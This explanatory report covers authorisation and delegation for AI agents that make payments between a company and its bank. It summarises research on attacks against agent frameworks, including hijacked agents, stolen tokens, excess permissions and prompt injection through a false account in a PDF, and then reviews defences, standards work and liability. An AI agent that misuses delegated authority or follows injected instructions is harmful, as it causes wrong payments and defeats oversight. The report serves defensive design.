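A bank can ask for a full chain only if its customers' software keeps one. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, a paper dated 31 August, examined how well current systems limit an agent whose language model an attacker fully controls. They considered four attacks:

- leading an agent to misuse authority it legitimately has
- reusing a stolen token
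- getting an agent to use permissions its task doesn't need
- taking over a sub-agent that has too much authority

They compared the defaults of four widely used systems with eight requirements. For LangGraph, they ran the attacks with a script in place of the language model. For two other agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the specification. They also reviewed nine existing standards and token formats. The last column lists those that they consider able to meet a requirement fully:

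| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP | Fully met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | No | Partly | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Authority only narrows | No | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tokens tied to their holder | No | Partly | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short-lived tokens | No | Yes | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | Partly | SPIFFE |
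| Cancellation that reaches every checkpoint | No | Partly | None |
| A log that shows tampering | No | No | None |
| Decisions made outside the model | No | Partly | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, while mutual TLS and DPoP make a caller prove that it has a certain key.

The three agent frameworks met none of the requirements, and all four attacks would succeed against their defaults. This is a less serious failing because none of them is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add one. The lack of a standard for cancellation or logging is more worrying for Mara's bank, because both are hard even inside one company, and here two organisations would have to coordinate them.

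The entries reflect the researchers' reading of the documents, and some contradict each other. For example, MCP gets partial credit for key replacement and cancellation in one table but none in another.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools, issues a narrower token at each hand-over and checks every call. It blocked the four attacks and 11 attempts to break the broker itself, and it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated hand-overs, a compromised sub-agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 with a broad token. Most of that difference follows from the set-up, since the broad token permitted every action and the narrow ones permitted only those in the task. The tests used no language model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

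The broker's tokens also rely on a shared secret key, as macaroons do. If Mara's company ran the broker, the bank would have to send every token to the broker for checking or hold a key that could forge tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi have therefore shown how existing methods might work together inside one organisation, which is easier than making them work between Mara's company and the bank.

Tools that other organisations can reach over the internet also often have missing or flawed authentication. The paper cites other researchers' study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers. Over 40% offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

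Otsuka and colleagues reached a similar view from the literature in April 2026. They describe five gaps:

- **Intent:** a valid credential doesn't show whether somebody has hijacked the agent that uses it.
- **Repeated delegation:** no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an agent three or four hops away.
- **Agent identity:** hundreds of copies of an agent can use the same credential.
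- **Oversight:** many organisations can't see what their agents are doing, and strict rules may lead staff to use unapproved ones.
- **Cost:** somebody still has to measure what all these checks would cost for a large number of agents.

The gap in oversight could make a strict bank's position worse. Suppose the bank accepts only agents with a managed identity and a full chain. A large company can provide both, but a small one may not have the staff or software. Its clerks might give an agent their banking password instead, which would leave the bank with less information than before. The survey doesn't measure how often this happens, but it cites a 2026 industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys. Those organisations would have no chain to send.

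### Who is writing common rules

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) coordinates much of the work. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked the public how agents should prove their authority and how to handle delegation when an agent acts on somebody's behalf. It also asked, "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" Other questions were how to log actions and intent so that nobody can alter the record, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation.

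These are the right questions for the Holm payment, but the first project would cover only part of it. Booth and colleagues planned to start with agents inside companies, where there is more control, and to leave out external agents from untrusted sources. To the bank, a customer's agent is closer to an external agent than an internal one.

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk for 10 November. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, says the resulting demonstration project is still at the planning stage. NIST intends to build an example with commercial products and publish a practical guide, which would help companies choose among existing methods but wouldn't oblige a bank to accept any of them.

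NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Who Is That Agent?*, a personal blog post by shiwani42, lists the initiative's three aims: industry-led standards with US leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to the National Law Review, the second aim is a bet that American companies will gain influence over agent systems worldwide if the protocols start in the US.

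CAISI separately asked for comments on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the responses and places Okta, GoDaddy and Ericsson in a large group that wants agents to have their own identities, with verifiable credentials, limited permissions and fast cancellation. It also reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. GoDaddy's version would tie agents to internet domain names, so a bank that adopted it would look for a signature from the domain's owner, which isn't necessarily the organisation that employs Mara.

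The OpenID Foundation, which published South's white paper on agent identity, also responded to NIST. In *OIDF responses to NIST on AI agent security*, Sarah Cecchetti, who chairs the foundation's subgroup on threats, says that "implementations differ wildly because this technology is so nascent". OWASP, a community that publishes lists of security risks, includes "identity and privilege abuse" in its top ten for agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that this category covers attacks that exploit delegation chains. OWASP suggests ways to reduce the risk but doesn't define a protocol that a company and its bank could both use.

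At the IETF, anyone can submit an individual draft. A draft gains more standing when a working group adopts it as shared work, although the group may still change or abandon it. The proposals for crossing organisations are at different stages:

| Proposal | Standing |
|---|---|
| Identity chaining | Adopted by the OAuth working group, and in the queue for publication as a Proposed Standard in August 2026 |
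| ID-JAG | Adopted by the OAuth working group, still a draft in May 2026 |
| Actor chains, from Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft of June 2026 |
| Identity Continuation Assertion | Individual draft of June 2026 |
| AIMS, an overall design for agent identity | Individual draft, with an unwritten security section in April 2026 |

The identity chaining entry follows the IETF's record for the draft by Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026). A draft's heading can be misleading about its status. McGuinness's continuation draft, for example, names the OAuth group and the standards track, though the group hasn't adopted it. The file name is more reliable, since adopted drafts begin with "draft-ietf" and individual ones usually with an author's name. The parts that carry a user's identity across one boundary are well advanced, but those that would carry the agents' names or cross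 a second boundary are still individual proposals.

### A person or an organisation?

The drafts so far assume the bank should learn who the user is through the company's login server. Two responses to NIST propose a different starting point.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a real, unique person without revealing their identity. Mara would have a different pseudonym at each service. Her agents would get authority for one task at a time, based on the intent she declared. Each hand-over of that authority would be signed, narrower than the last and traceable to her pseudonym.

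This would solve much of the privacy problem, because the bank and the invoicing service couldn't compare names. But the company would still have to vouch that Mara works for it and is allowed to spend EUR 2,000 of its money, because a proof that she is a real person doesn't show either.

The think tank also argues that tying authority to intent stops prompt injection from affecting the outcome, and it reports near-perfect resistance on standard tests. With the false account in Holm's PDF, this is true only if Mara's declaration specifies the correct account.

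SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software, proposed nearly the opposite. Each agent would have its own lasting identity, tied to an organisation, and would be given permissions for purposes that people can understand. The bank might register the company's assistant and allow it to pay suppliers up to a set amount without asking anyone to approve each payment.

That suits a bank whose contract is with the company rather than Mara, and the company never has to disclose her name. But the bank would then treat payments for Jon and Mara alike, and would depend on the company to stop Jon. This is last-hop checking again, and it is reasonable only if the company accepts responsibility for what its agents send. A middle course would be to register the agent to the company and add a pseudonym for Mara with her own payment limit. The bank could then refuse payments above that limit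 without learning her name.

### Who answers for a bad payment

Two coalitions of companies told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility for it. According to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, they want records that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did. A signed request chain helps with the reconstruction, but it leaves much of the argument about responsibility open:

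| What went wrong | What the record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The bank paid EUR 12,000 on a grant for EUR 1,200 | The payment exceeded the grant | How much the bank must repay |
| An agent raised the amount before the request reached the bank | At which hand-over the amount changed, if every agent signed its own step | Whether the agent's developer, its operator or the company bears the loss |
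| EUR 1,200 went to the false account in Holm's PDF | Every hand-over was valid | Who should have noticed the false account |
| Jon used Mara's computer while she was at lunch | The request came from her login | Who typed it |

Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. They note that the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. The company and the bank can still agree in their contract who bears which loss, and the record can then show which clause applies. The contract should also specify what counts as approval, because a valid signature doesn't prove that Mara read what she signed.

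The type of signature matters more in a dispute than in normal operation. If the company and the bank share a secret key, as the agents in the NTNU prototype did, either of them could have written the record, so the record proves little against either one. With public-key signatures, the bank can show that a grant was signed with the company's key. The company can still claim that somebody stole the key, and the chain can't show whether that is true.

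If the privacy measures give Mara a different identifier at each service, only the company's login server can connect the entries in the services' logs. In a dispute with the bank, the company would then control the records needed to trace the payment. The company and the bank could agree beforehand that each will keep signed copies of the grants and hand-overs it receives, and that an independent auditor may have the login server match the identifiers.
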